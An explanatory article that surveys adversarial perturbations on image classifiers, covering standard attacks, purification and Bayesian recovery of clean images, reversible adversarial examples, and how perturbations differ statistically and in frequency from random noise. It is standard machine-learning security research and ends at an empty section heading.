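# The distribution of adversarial perturbations: why it is hard to learn and whether clean images can be recovered

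## What does it mean to recover the clean image?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to make a machine-learning system give a wrong answer. The best-studied case is image classification, where a small change to the pixel values, often too small for a person to notice, makes a classifier misidentify an object it had identified correctly. Researchers call this change an adversarial perturbation. Most work on adversarial perturbations aims to build classifiers that withstand them or detectors that flag the altered images. A smaller body of work aims to recover the original image from the altered one.

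### Classifiers and gradients

A classifier takes an image as a list of numbers. Much of the research uses CIFAR-10, which *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) describes as a collection of 60,000 colour images of ten kinds of object, each 32 by 32 pixels. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so an image consists of 3,072 numbers. Image files store each number as one of 256 brightness levels, from 0 to 255. Researchers usually divide by 255, so that the values run from 0 to 1 and one level is a step of 1/255.

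The classifier f is a neural network that turns this list into one probability per class, and its answer is the label of the class with the highest probability. The loss L(f(x), y) measures how bad the network's output is for an image x with correct label y, and it rises as the probability assigned to y falls. A training algorithm adjusts the network's internal parameters to lower the loss while keeping the images fixed. It chooses the direction of the adjustment using the gradient, which lists the rate at which the loss changes with each parameter.

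An attacker keeps the model's parameters fixed and computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, ∇ₓL. For a CIFAR-10 image, this gradient is a list of 3,072 numbers, one per pixel value, and the sign of each number shows whether raising that value would raise or lower the loss.

### Attacks and their budgets

Gong, Yao and colleagues (2022), in *Reverse Engineering of Imperceptible Adversarial Image Perturbations*, write the whole procedure in one line:

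δ = A(x, f, ε), with x' = x + δ.

Here x is the clean image, A the attack algorithm, δ the perturbation and x' the adversarial example. The budget ε is the largest perturbation size allowed. Without a limit the problem would be trivial, since an attacker could replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog. The limit rests on the assumption that a small enough change, under the chosen measure of distance, does not change the picture's true class (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*).

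Two such measures, or norms, matter here. The ℓ∞ norm of δ is its largest entry in absolute value, so an ℓ∞ budget of ε allows every pixel value to change, but none by more than ε. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of δ, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Carlini and Wagner (2016) concede in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* that neither norm matches human perception perfectly.

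Work on recovery repeatedly uses the attacks FGSM, PGD and CW. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step, moving every pixel value by the full budget ε in the direction that raises the loss, so that δ = ε · sign(∇ₓL). *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced FGSM and explained why such a crude step works. Suppose the classifier's score were a weighted sum of n pixel values, with weights of average size m. Moving each value by ε in the direction of its weight would then shift the score by ε · m · n. This shift grows with the number of pixels, even though no pixel value changes by more than ε.

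Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of the same kind. It recomputes the gradient at each step and, if the total change exceeds the budget, moves the image back to the nearest point within the budget. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) start PGD from random points within the budget and conjecture that an attacker using only gradients will not do much better.

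The Carlini and Wagner (CW) attack searches for the smallest change δ to an image x that makes the classifier give the wrong answer the attacker wants. It minimises ‖δ‖ + c · g(x + δ), where g is zero or negative exactly when the attack succeeds. A search over the constant c finds the smallest value at which the attack still works.

A common budget on CIFAR-10 is ε = 8/255 under the ℓ∞ norm, or eight brightness levels per value. If all 3,072 values move by that much, the Euclidean length of δ is √3072 × 8/255 ≈ 1.74, the maximum this budget allows. FGSM comes close to this maximum by design, but CW perturbations are much shorter. *Luring of transferable adversarial perturbations in the black-box paradigm* (2020) reports that their average length was 0.42 on an undefended CIFAR-10 network, while their largest single entry averaged 0.04, or about ten brightness levels. A typical CW perturbation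 is therefore short but uneven, and would exceed an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255.

Either kind of change can reduce a classifier's accuracy to almost zero. *FlowPure* (Collaert, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2025) reports that a standard CIFAR-10 classifier had 95.81% accuracy on clean test images, 0.04% under ten steps of PGD at 8/255, and 0% under CW.

### The inverse problem

Recovering the clean image means estimating x from the attacked image x' alone. Because x' is the sum of x and the perturbation δ, an estimate of either x or δ gives an estimate of the other. Gong and colleagues treat recovery as forensics and hope to infer the attacker's goal from δ. Collaert and colleagues want a defence, so they place a purifier in front of the classifier. The purifier is a function whose output should be close to the clean image whether or not the input was attacked. The classifier doesn't need retraining.

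A defender who knows the attack cannot simply rerun it and subtract the result, because the perturbation δ = A(x, f, ε) depends on the clean image x, which the defender doesn't have. An FGSM step computed at x' uses the gradient at x', whose signs may differ from those of the gradient at x. FGSM and PGD in their basic form also require the correct label and the budget ε. The defender cannot read the label off from x', since the classifier gets x' wrong, and only the attacker knows the budget. More than one clean image may also lead to the same x'. A purifier can therefore only return an estimate of x, and there is more than one way to grade that estimate.

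### Pixels, labels and accuracy

Pixel error is the Euclidean distance between the purifier's output and the true clean image, averaged over a test set. Gong and colleagues also use label agreement (which they call prediction alignment), the share of test images for which the classifier gives the purified and clean versions the same label. Robust accuracy is the share of attacked images that the purifier and classifier together label correctly, and clean accuracy is the same share for unattacked images. Unlike accuracy, label agreement counts a match with the classifier's label for the clean image even when that label is wrong.

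A perfect recovery would have zero pixel error and full label agreement, but among imperfect recoveries, the one with the larger pixel error can restore more labels. Gong and colleagues compared two networks of the same design, both trained on pairs of attacked and clean images from ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in 1,000 classes. The first was trained only to reduce pixel error. Its average error was 9.32, and it restored the label in 42.80% of cases. The second network's training also penalised mismatched labels and used cropped and recombined images as additional examples. Its average error was higher, at 13.04, but it restored the label in 85.71% of cases. The contrast was greater on CIFAR-10 images under PGD at 8/255, an attack setting absent from the training data of both networks. There, the first network had an error of 0.94 and restored 9.90% of labels, while the second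 had an error of 1.52 and restored 71.80%.

The first network's pixel error of 0.94 is respectable, since it is little more than half the length of the largest perturbation the budget allows. But CW can fool an undefended network with a change of about 0.42. The comparison is rough because the two figures come from different classifiers, though an error of 0.94 clearly leaves room for a perturbation that still works. Euclidean distance counts error in every direction equally, so an error of 1.52 can be harmless if it lies mostly in directions to which the classifier barely responds.

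In a cruder trial, Gong and colleagues restored almost all the correct labels while moving the images further from their originals. They took attacked images that lay an average of 20.60 from the originals and ran PGD on them again, this time towards the correct label. With twenty steps and a budget of 20/255, label agreement reached 99.80%, while the average distance grew to 27.53. (The caption of their table names CIFAR-10, but distances this large fit only larger images such as ImageNet's.) A defender could not use the procedure as it stands, because it requires the correct label, but it shows that a second perturbation can cancel the first one's effect on the classifier while both remain in the image.

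Some purifiers add random noise, so the same image may be classified correctly on one run and incorrectly on the next. Collaert and colleagues therefore run each image ten times and report both the average accuracy and a stricter figure, which counts an image as a failure if any of the ten answers is wrong. For DiffPure, a well-known purifier of this kind, the two figures against PGD on CIFAR-10 are 89.10% and 72.25%. Reporting only the average can make a purifier look much safer than it is against someone who can submit the same image repeatedly.

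### What the attacker knows

Interpreting a robust accuracy requires knowing which attacker it refers to. An unaware attacker knows the classifier and all its parameters but does not know that a purifier precedes it, and so computes δ = A(x, f, ε) as above. Collaert and colleagues call this attacker "preprocessor-blind"; *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, where the defence is a detector, uses the corresponding term "zero-knowledge". An adaptive attacker also knows the purifier R. The whole system is f∘R, the classifier applied to the purifier's output, so the adaptive attacker computes δ = A(x, f∘R, ε). The attack succeeds only if the perturbation still works after purification.

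A purifier can work much better against attackers who are unaware of it than against adaptive ones. Collaert and colleagues trained a purifier on PGD examples that raised a CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy from 0.04% to 92.23% against unaware attackers using PGD. Against an adaptive attacker, accuracy was 1.17%.

Researchers disagree about which figure deserves attention. Carlini and colleagues see no reason to study the unaware attacker, because withstanding one is "an absolute bare-minimum" that doesn't show how a defence will fare later. They follow a principle from cryptography that a defender should assume the method is public and keep secret only what is easy to replace, such as a key. Collaert and colleagues answer that real attackers often work from openly available classifiers and interact little with the system they target, so the unaware case is closer to practice. Fenaux and Kerschbaum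 (2024), in *SoK*, complain that research on attacks has seldom formalised what the attacker knows, which makes results hard to compare.

Carlini and colleagues have the stronger argument on security, since a defence that depends on attackers not knowing about it is fragile. But the unaware attacker is still useful for studying recovery. This attacker's rule for producing δ does not change when the defender installs a purifier, so one can ask whether that fixed rule is reversible. A high score in this setting is evidence about recovery, but very little evidence of protection.

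### The analogy with denoising

Denoising is a long-standing recovery problem in image processing. A camera sensor adds a small random error to each pixel value, and a denoiser has to remove these errors. In the standard model, the errors follow a Gaussian, or bell-shaped, distribution with mean zero and known spread. They are also independent of the image, so the same noise could have been added to any other photograph. Training data are easy to make, because anyone can add random numbers to a clean image and keep both versions. A network can learn to tell the photograph from the noise because photographs have edges, textures and smooth areas, while the noise has no pattern.

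Purification takes the same approach as denoising, sometimes with the same network. Gong and colleagues use DnCNN, which was designed for removing Gaussian noise, but train it on attacked images instead of noisy ones. Other purifiers, including DiffPure, add Gaussian noise to the attacked image, enough to mask the perturbation, as Collaert and colleagues explain. A diffusion model, which is a generative network trained to remove Gaussian noise of known strength step by step, then removes the added noise and may remove the perturbation with it. The added noise also hides some of the detail needed to classify the image correctly. DiffPure lowered a classifier's accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images from 95.81% to 89.99%.

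These methods all treat δ as the noise. Ordinary denoising assumes that the noise is independent of the image, but an attacker computes δ from the image. How much this matters depends on the perturbation distribution p(δ | x), the probability that a given attack, classifier and budget produce δ for the image x. With these fixed, FGSM always produces the same δ for a given image, so that δ has probability one. PGD starts from a random point, so it can produce different δ for the same image. Mądry and colleagues restarted it as many as 100,000 times around single images and found many widely separated end points with nearly the same loss. The distribution of Gaussian noise can be written in one line, and a denoiser can use it directly. What does p(δ | x) look like for a real attack, and what could a defender who knew it do that today's purifiers cannot?

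## Why would knowing the distribution make recovery possible?

A defender who knew p(δ | x) could work out how probable each possible clean image is, given the attacked image x'. The calculation is Bayes' rule:

p(x | x') = p(x) · p(x' | x) / p(x').

The left-hand side is the posterior, the probability that x was the clean image once the defender has seen x'. The attack turns x into x' exactly when it produces the perturbation δ = x' − x, so p(x' | x) equals p(δ = x' − x | x). The denominator p(x') is the same for every candidate x and only makes the probabilities sum to one. Leaving it out gives

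p(x | x') ∝ p(x) · p(δ = x' − x | x),

where ∝ means "is proportional to".

The prior p(x) measures how common an image is among clean images. It is higher for an ordinary photograph of a cat than for the same photograph covered in faint speckle. The second factor, p(δ | x), measures how likely the attack is to add the perturbation δ to x. Even a natural photograph is a poor candidate if the attack would have altered it differently.

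Zhang, Luo and Zhang (2023), in *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness via Score-Based Optimization*, start from this formula but say they have no information about the perturbation distribution. Their experiments without it show what it contributes. They first left it out and moved x' step by step towards images that are more probable under a diffusion model. After enough steps, accuracy fell on both clean and attacked images because the images gradually lost their own content. They also tried treating the perturbation as Gaussian noise, which amounts to a penalty on distance from x'. Clean accuracy stayed high, but robust accuracy dropped sharply, presumably because the penalty preserved the perturbation along with the image content.

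More recent purifiers make similar substitutions. *TARO* (Wesego and Rooshenas, 2026) uses a Gaussian term in the simplest case and otherwise a network trained on generated attacks. *NAPPure* (2025) searches for the clean image and the perturbation together, with a separate prior that penalises large perturbations. Because this prior is separate, it does not account for how δ depends on x.

The posterior covers all candidate images, and the best way to reduce it to one answer depends on the goal. The average of the candidates, weighted by their posterior probabilities, has the smallest expected squared pixel error. For the label, Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025), in *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness*, add up the probability of each class over all candidates:

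p(y | x') = Σₓ p(y | x) · p(x | x').

They point out that most purifiers instead keep a single restored image and discard the uncertainty about it.

### Attacks without randomness

When an attack involves no randomness, as with FGSM, multiplying by p(δ | x) rules out every candidate except those the attack would have turned into x'. The posterior is then the prior restricted to the remaining candidates. If only one image remains, the defender recovers it exactly, however large the perturbation was.

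FGSM moves each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image up or down by ε. If the defender knows ε and no value has hit the end of the brightness range, there are 2³⁰⁷², or about 10⁹²⁵, candidates for the clean image. The defender can test any one of them by running FGSM on it with its correct label and checking whether the result is x'. There are far too many to test them all, so knowing the rule determines which images are possible but doesn't give the defender a practical way to find them.

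### An example in 100 dimensions

In a simpler setting, the defender can do the whole calculation by hand. The example below simplifies a model from *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018).

Suppose an "image" is a list of 100 numbers that belongs to class y = +1 or y = −1 with equal probability. Each coordinate xᵢ follows a Gaussian distribution with mean 0.3 · y · sᵢ and variance 1, where the signs sᵢ are a fixed pattern of +1s and −1s that everyone knows. A single coordinate would identify the class only 62% of the time. The best classifier uses the sign of the score T = Σ sᵢxᵢ, which has mean +30 for class +1, mean −30 for class −1, and a standard deviation of 10 in both. An error requires T to be at least three standard deviations from its mean, so clean accuracy is about 99.9%.

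The attack shifts every coordinate by 0.6 against the true class: δᵢ = −0.6 · y · sᵢ. FGSM with a budget of 0.6 would produce the same shifts on this classifier. Each shift is smaller than the natural spread of its coordinate, but together they move T by 60. Scores for class +1 now centre on −30 and scores for class −1 on +30, so the classifier is wrong about 99.9% of the time.

Suppose a clean image of class +1 has a score of 34, and the attack lowers it to −26, so the classifier answers −1. A defender who knows the rule considers two explanations. If the true class is +1, the clean score was −26 + 60 = 34, which is 0.4 standard deviations from the mean of that class. If the true class is −1, the clean score was −26 − 60 = −86, which is 5.6 standard deviations from the mean. The first explanation is about six million times as probable, so the defender reverses the classifier's answer and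 adds 0.6 · sᵢ back to each coordinate, which recovers the original image exactly.

This works for about 99.9% of attacked images. In the remaining cases, the defender picks the wrong class and shifts the image further in the wrong direction, leaving every coordinate off by 1.2.

A purifier with a perfect prior and no knowledge of the attack would fail here. Attacked images of class +1 have exactly the same distribution as clean images of class −1, so they look natural and the prior provides no basis for changing them.

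Gaussian noise of the same typical length affects the label much less than the attack does, but it can't be fully removed. Suppose each coordinate receives independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.6. The classifier is still right about 99.5% of the time, because the random errors mostly cancel in the sum. Even a defender who knows the noise distribution and the class can reduce the typical Euclidean error only from 6 to about 5.1, since 100 independent random values remain unknown. A defender who knows the attack's distribution only has to choose between two classes, and can then completely undo the perturbation that fooled the classifier.

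### Two ways to make recovery fail

Now suppose the attacker alters only half of the images, chosen at random. An image with a score of −26 could be a clean member of class −1 or an attacked member of class +1. These two groups have the same distribution and are equally common, so the image is equally likely to have either label. This holds for every possible x', and no amount of computation or training data would help.

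The clean image is almost certainly either x' itself or x' with 0.6 · sᵢ added to each coordinate, with equal probability. The guess with the smallest expected squared error is halfway between the two, so it is never the clean image. Its score is 4, which is too close to zero for the classifier's answer to mean much.

A defender who knows the share of attacked images can do better than chance if that share is not one half. If 10% are attacked, trusting the classifier gives about 90% accuracy, and if 90% are attacked, reversing its answer gives the same accuracy.

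Recovery also fails if the attacker alters every image but shifts the coordinates by only 0.3. Both classes then have mean zero in every coordinate, and their attacked images follow the same distribution. For any x', the defender has two equally probable candidates, one from each class, which are a Euclidean distance of 6 apart. The attacked image therefore gives no information about the label, even though the shift is half as large as the one the defender could undo almost perfectly.

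The table shows accuracy for shifts between these cases, with every image attacked.

| Shift per coordinate | Accuracy of the unchanged classifier | Accuracy of a defender who knows the shift |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 0.1 | 97.7% | 97.7% |
| 0.2 | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| 0.3 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.4 | 15.9% | 84.1% |
| 0.5 | 2.3% | 97.7% |
| 0.6 | 0.1% | 99.9% |

An attacker with a budget of 0.6 should use all of it to fool the classifier as often as possible, but should stop at 0.3 if they expect an informed defender. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal, 2019) derives the smallest error that any classifier can achieve against the best attack on two Gaussian classes. In this example, that error is 50% for every budget of 0.3 or more.

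### What the defender has to know

The near-perfect recovery in the example depends on knowing the rule, its strength and its frequency. Knowing the rule includes knowing the classifier's weights, which determine the signs sᵢ.

A mistake about the attack's strength can have little effect or make most of the defender's answers wrong. Suppose the defender assumes a shift of 0.6 and the attacker used 0.5. Reversing the classifier's answer is still right 97.7% of the time, and the restored image is off by 0.1 in each coordinate. If the attacker used 0.2, the classifier is still right on 84.1% of attacked images, and reversing its answers makes the defender wrong on all of those. The half-attacked case shows that frequency matters too, because an attack that can be undone perfectly when applied to every image can become irreversible when attacked images are mixed with clean ones.

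Even complete knowledge of the distribution may not make recovery possible, because an attack can send different clean images to the same point. Bhagoji and colleagues call two examples from different classes "adversarially indistinguishable" if an attacker can move both to the same point, since any classifier will then get at least one of them wrong. For recovery, such collisions matter when the possible originals are similarly probable. The 0.6 shift also leaves two candidates for every x', but one of them nearly always has negligible probability under the prior. With a shift of 0.3, the two candidates are equally probable under the prior.

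Arce and colleagues tried the Bayesian calculation on MNIST, a dataset of small images of handwritten digits. They used the training images as a stand-in for all possible clean images. For each x', they weighted every training image by the probability that the attack would have turned it into x', then took the weighted average of the label probabilities. Under a 50-step PGD attack with an ℓ2 budget of 2, this method was 81% accurate, compared with 6% for the undefended network. On clean images, it lowered accuracy from 96% to 89%.

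The accuracy is encouraging, but this method can recover only a label, because the true clean image is not among the training images. Its probabilities were also poor. On clean images, the average penalty for assigning too little probability to the correct label rose from 0.12 to 3.46. Exact prior and perturbation distributions would have produced reliable probabilities, so the approximations must have been rough. Arce and colleagues add that the method needs the whole training set for every prediction, and that for attacks with many steps one can usually simulate p(x' | x) but not evaluate it.

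### Attacks designed to be undone

Some researchers avoid the problem of unknown rules by designing the attack and the recovery together. They do this for privacy, so that a user can post an altered photograph that image-recognition software misclassifies, then restore the original later.

*Self-recoverable Adversarial Examples* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) trains two networks together. A generator takes a clean image and produces a small, hard-to-notice perturbation meant to fool a target classifier. A recovery network takes the altered image and estimates the perturbation, which is then subtracted. The recovery network trains on the generator's output throughout, so it learns to undo the perturbations the generator currently produces. A component between the two networks reduces the resolution of the perturbation and enlarges it again, because simpler patterns are easier to estimate.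 The method relies on this step rather than on a penalty for recovery errors in the generator's loss. The simplification lowered the attack's success rate from 98% to between 90% and 95%.

In one of their experiments, the altered images had a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 32.21 decibels, a typical error of about six brightness levels per pixel value, and the classifier labelled 2.10% of them correctly. Recovery raised the ratio to 48.03 decibels, an error of about one level, and the accuracy to 82.76%. Training the recovery network only to restore the label gave almost the same accuracy, 82.22%, but left a typical error of about 14 levels, more than the attack had caused. With Gong and colleagues' networks, too, restoring the correct labels did not require restoring the original pixels.

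General-purpose defences did much worse on these images. The attack still succeeded 71% to 94% of the time when the classifier had an existing defence in front of it. A network trained on this generator could therefore remove perturbations that usually still worked against general-purpose defences. That fits the Bayesian argument, although the recovery network never explicitly calculates a posterior.

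Reversible adversarial examples store the information needed for recovery inside the image. In *Reversible Adversarial Examples*, Liu, Hou and colleagues (2018) first compute x' and δ in the usual way. They then write δ into x' using reversible data hiding, which encodes a message in small pixel changes that can later be removed exactly. Anyone who extracts δ, restores x', and subtracts δ from it recovers the original without error, because δ doesn't have to be estimated.

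The hidden message changes the pixels, which can weaken the attack. On 10,000 ImageNet images, CW perturbations fooled the classifier 99.43% of the time before the message was added and 95.77% afterwards. The success rate of a weak iterative gradient attack fell from 48.45% to 28.39%.

An image also has limited space for storing the perturbation. Yin, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Reversible Adversarial Attack based on Reversible Image Transformation*, give the example of a panda photograph under a strong CW attack. Storing the perturbation would have taken 316,311 bits, but the image could hold only 114,986. They instead rearranged and adjusted blocks of the original photograph until it resembled the attacked one, and stored the 105,966 bits of instructions needed to reverse these steps.

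Later versions hide more information, and some no longer recover the image exactly. Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Imperceptible and Reversible Adversarial Examples against Vision-Language Models for Privacy Protection*, embed the entire original image with an invertible neural network, whose calculation can be run backwards. The recovered image is very close to the original but not identical. *DP-TRAE* (2025) describes its recovery as lossless and reports that the classifier labelled all restored images correctly, but its signal-to-noise ratio of 48.94 decibels implies small differences remained.

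None of these results shows that a defender can undo a hostile attack. In Liu and colleagues' method, the person making the perturbation supplies the answer along with the image, but an ordinary FGSM or PGD example contains no such message. With self-recoverable examples, the same people choose the attack and train its inverse, so they know the attack's rule, its strength and which images it altered. They can also change the attack if it is too hard to reverse. A hostile attacker wants the attack to be hard to reverse and can choose the equivalent of the 0.3 shift.

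However, some people who alter images do not want others to restore them, and these cases are closer to a hostile attack. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied an existing method for protecting photographs of faces from recognition software in *Asymmetric Invertible Threat*. Purifiers such as DiffPure weakened the protection, and a network trained with supervision to reverse the alteration weakened it more. Their own method makes the perturbation depend on a secret key and trains it against a network that attempts recovery without the key. This method resisted the recovery attempts they tested, though they claim no general guarantee. An outsider can therefore sometimes learn to approximately reverse perturbations without help from whoever made them, if the perturbations follow a pattern that can be learned from examples.

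## How do adversarial perturbations differ from random noise?

An adversarial perturbation can look much like Gaussian noise, and some of its simplest statistics are similar. The two differ mostly in how their pixel values combine.

### Individual pixel values

FGSM perturbations have the simplest distribution. Every value is +ε or −ε, except where the gradient is exactly zero or the pixel would leave the brightness range.

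PGD tends to leave many perturbation values at or near the same two limits, +ε and −ε. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026), for example, PGD starts from one random point within the budget and takes 20 steps of 0.25ε. A value whose gradient keeps the same sign reaches its limit within eight steps, wherever it started, and then stays there. A value whose gradient keeps changing sign can end up anywhere in between. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes PGD as usually travelling along the boundary of the allowed region. How many values reach a limit depends on the settings. With ten steps of 1.6/255 and a budget of 16/255, a value that starts at zero reaches its limit only if all ten steps go the same way.

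Attacks that look for the smallest successful change produce a very different distribution. *Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images* (Tabacof and Valle, 2015) used a search similar to CW on two MNIST classifiers and one ImageNet classifier, attacking 125 images for each. It measured the perturbations' excess kurtosis, which is zero for a Gaussian and positive when a distribution has more extreme values than a Gaussian of the same variance. The averages were 7.8 and 17.6 on MNIST and 6.5 on ImageNet, so a few pixels changed far more than the rest. An FGSM perturbation with equal numbers of +ε and −ε has an excess kurtosis of −2, the lowest possible value.

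The CW perturbations on CIFAR-10 described earlier also seem to have heavy tails. The largest change in each perturbation averaged more than five times the typical size, while the largest of 3,072 Gaussian values would usually be a little under four times the typical size.

Cha, Ko and colleagues, in *NCIS*, studied small patches of perturbations instead of whole images. They ran PGD on 1,000 ImageNet images with five budgets between 1/255 and 16/255, then cropped 100 random square patches from each of the 5,000 resulting perturbations. The values in these 500,000 patches had means near zero and little skewness (lopsidedness). Cha and colleagues conclude that the perturbations are roughly symmetric around zero and base a purifier on that observation.

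These results are compatible because mean, skewness and kurtosis measure different properties of a distribution. A distribution that takes the values +ε and −ε with equal probability, a Gaussian and a heavy-tailed distribution can all have zero mean and no skew. Tabacof and Valle also found average skewness close to zero in two of their three cases and only −0.5 in the third. The attacks differ mainly in how the size of the change varies across pixels. FGSM changes every pixel by the same amount, while a minimal attack concentrates the change on the pixels where it has the most effect.

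Symmetry around zero also doesn't show whether the perturbation depends on the image. In the 100-coordinate example, the attack shifts each coordinate by −0.6 · y · sᵢ. Across many images from both classes, each coordinate moves up as often as down, so the histogram of its shifts has zero mean and no skew. Yet the class y determines all 100 shifts, and any one shift can be used to work out the other 99.

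### Why the arrangement matters

The weighted-sum classifier used earlier to explain FGSM also shows how much the arrangement matters. Suppose its d weights are independent Gaussian numbers with mean zero and standard deviation σ. A perturbation that changes every value by ε can either match the signs of the weights or use random signs:

- With matching signs, every term pushes the score the same way. The average size of a weight is σ√(2/π), so the score moves by about εσd√(2/π).
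- With random signs, most terms cancel. The typical movement, measured as a standard deviation, is only εσ√d.

The adversarial perturbation changes the score √(2d/π) times as much as random noise typically does, which is about 44 times for a CIFAR-10 image, where d is 3,072. Both perturbations have the same Euclidean length and the same largest entry, and a histogram of their values would look the same. Only one of the 2³⁰⁷² possible sign patterns produces the largest increase in the score, so random noise will practically never match it.

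An attacker who matches only 60% of the weights' signs, with no preference for large or small weights, still moves the score about nine times as far as random signs typically do. A defender who measured only the values of δ would see nothing unusual. Even the full list of signs would look like noise to someone who did not know the weights, because the signs of independent Gaussian weights are as random as coin tosses.

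Tabacof and Valle tested how real classifiers respond to random noise by adding Gaussian noise to clean and attacked images. They varied the noise's variance from 1/32 to 32 times that of the adversarial perturbation and drew new noise 100 times at each level. The labels of clean images were very stable. Attacked images changed label more easily, but moving all of them out of the wrong class took considerably stronger noise than the adversarial perturbation.

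They then drew each noise value independently from the measured distribution of the perturbation's values, which kept the heavy tails but destroyed the arrangement of the values. On ImageNet, this noise changed more labels than Gaussian noise of the same variance, so the heavy tails have some effect by themselves. On MNIST, the two kinds of noise had similar effects.

### Coarse and fine patterns

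Trained networks respond to edges, textures and shapes, so their gradients at neighbouring pixels are usually related. Researchers often study the resulting patterns by splitting a perturbation into frequencies. Low frequencies are gradual changes across the image, such as broad shading, and high frequencies are rapid changes from one pixel to the next. Independent noise has the same average strength at every frequency.

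Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021) found, in *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*, that the frequencies at which adversarial perturbations most affect a classifier depend on the dataset. They divided images into 64 frequencies and measured how strongly a classifier's output responded to each frequency of a PGD perturbation. On CIFAR-10, an ordinary classifier responded most to high frequencies. On ImageNet and on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version with 200 classes, it responded most to low to middle frequencies. The results were similar with other network designs, other image sizes and ℓ2 attacks. Perturbations are commonly thought to be high-frequency noise, which would make them easy to filter out, but the researchers call this a misconception that arose because many early experiments used CIFAR-10.

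A second experiment helps explain the difference. Maiya and colleagues trained classifiers on images after removing 90% of the lowest quarter of frequencies. Accuracy fell by about 2% on CIFAR-10, 10% on Tiny ImageNet and 35% on ImageNet. The ImageNet classifier therefore depended far more on coarse patterns than the other two, and an attacker could exploit that dependence.

The classifier also matters. When Maiya and colleagues trained the CIFAR-10 classifier on attacked images to make it more robust, its response shifted towards lower frequencies. *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2023) likewise concludes that the frequencies of a perturbation depend on both the dataset and the frequencies the model relies on. In that study's CIFAR-10 experiments, perturbations still substantially reduced accuracy after a filter had removed either their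 high or their low frequencies. Blurring an image would therefore leave some of the harmful pattern in place.

Some of the high-frequency content comes from the attack algorithm. FGSM and ℓ∞ PGD keep only the sign of each gradient value, which turns a smooth wave into abrupt jumps between +ε and −ε. Maiya and colleagues note that this introduces high frequencies even when the attacker restricts the gradient to low ones. Their ℓ2 attack, which has no sign step, stayed within the chosen frequencies.

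More recent work has not settled the question. *Disrupting Semantic and Abstract Features for Better Adversarial Transferability* (2025) still cites earlier studies that attribute a model's vulnerability to its reliance on high frequencies. *Towards a Novel Perspective on Adversarial Examples Driven by Frequency* (2024) takes an intermediate position. It tests FGSM and PGD on three datasets and four classifiers, repeatedly separating images into coarse and fine parts and comparing each part before and after the attack. The largest differences were in the finer components of the coarse part, but no choice of components completely separated the perturbation from the image.

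That comparison uses cosine similarity, which measures change relative to the image's existing content. Photographs contain little fine detail compared with broad shading, so a perturbation that was equally strong at every level of detail would also appear to change the fine detail most. The study therefore gives better evidence that perturbations overlap with image content than it does about which level of detail contains most of the perturbation.

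### Patterns that work on many images

FGSM, PGD and CW compute a new perturbation for each image, but some perturbations, called universal perturbations, work on many images. *Adversarial Attack across Datasets* (2021) cites earlier work that found universal perturbations to be mainly high-frequency too. It proposes an attack based on a sine wave, so the attacker only has to choose the wave's frequency, direction and starting point.

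The attack in *Almost for Free* (2026) fools classifiers with a small image filter, which replaces each pixel with a weighted combination of its neighbours. One version optimises a 5-by-5 filter on 1,000 ImageNet images. The filter stays the same for every image, but the perturbation varies because it depends on the image's content. The attack does not aim at a particular wrong class, yet at a typical change of about eight brightness levels, one network labelled 39.1% of the images that fooled it "window screen". An even spread over the 1,000 classes would give each one 0.1%. Other common labels were "spider web", "harp" and "shopping basket". All four objects have fine lines or grids, so the filter probably creates a texture that the network associates with them.

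Networks that remove Gaussian noise, called denoisers, are vulnerable to similar perturbations on different images, much more so than classifiers are. In *Adversarial Transferability in Deep Denoising Models*, Ning, Sun and colleagues (2024) attacked denoisers to degrade their output. Perturbations computed for one denoiser also harmed others with different designs or different training images, and the vulnerable directions were similar whatever the picture showed. The most harmful directions were close to that of the Gaussian noise already in the image. Ning and colleagues attribute the similarity to the fact that all these networks were trained on Gaussian noise, and say that transfer this strong is uncommon between image classifiers. A classifier must respond to a picture's content, which gives an attacker more reason to tailor each perturbation to the picture.

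### Perturbations as features of another class

The pattern in a perturbation can even be useful for classification. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) defines a feature as any function that turns an image into a number. A feature f is useful if it tends to agree with the correct label. For two classes labelled +1 and −1, this means that the average of y · f(x) is positive, where x is an image and y is its label. The feature is robust if the average stays positive when an attacker changes each image within the budget to make y · f(x) as small as possible. A useful feature that fails this test is non-robust, which means that it helps classify ordinary images but an attacker can reverse it.

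To test whether real perturbations contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that appears mislabelled. For each image, they chose a target class at random, added a small perturbation that made an ordinary classifier choose that class, and labelled the image as that class. A picture that still looked like a dog to a person might now be labelled "cat". A new classifier trained on this set achieved good accuracy on the original test images, which were unperturbed and correctly labelled.

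Random noise could not produce this result. Because the target classes were random, the visible content of the training images gave almost no information about the new labels. If the perturbations had also been unrelated to the labels, the classifier would have performed at chance on the test images. It must have learned patterns in the perturbations that also occur in real photographs of the target classes.

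The experiment also worked when every class had a fixed replacement, for example when all dog images were labeled as cats. Learning from the visible content would then have led the classifier to mislabel the test images, but it still learned enough from the perturbations to do well on them. Ilyas and colleagues suggest that a perturbation made for one classifier often fools another because both are likely to have learned similar non-robust features.

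Not every perturbation has this property. Ilyas and colleagues cite Nakkiran, who constructed adversarial examples from which a classifier cannot learn to label ordinary images. Their result therefore shows that attacks can use real class features, but not that they always do. When an attack does use them, a purifier that relies only on the prior may leave the perturbation in place, as in the 100-coordinate example.

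### Identifying the attack

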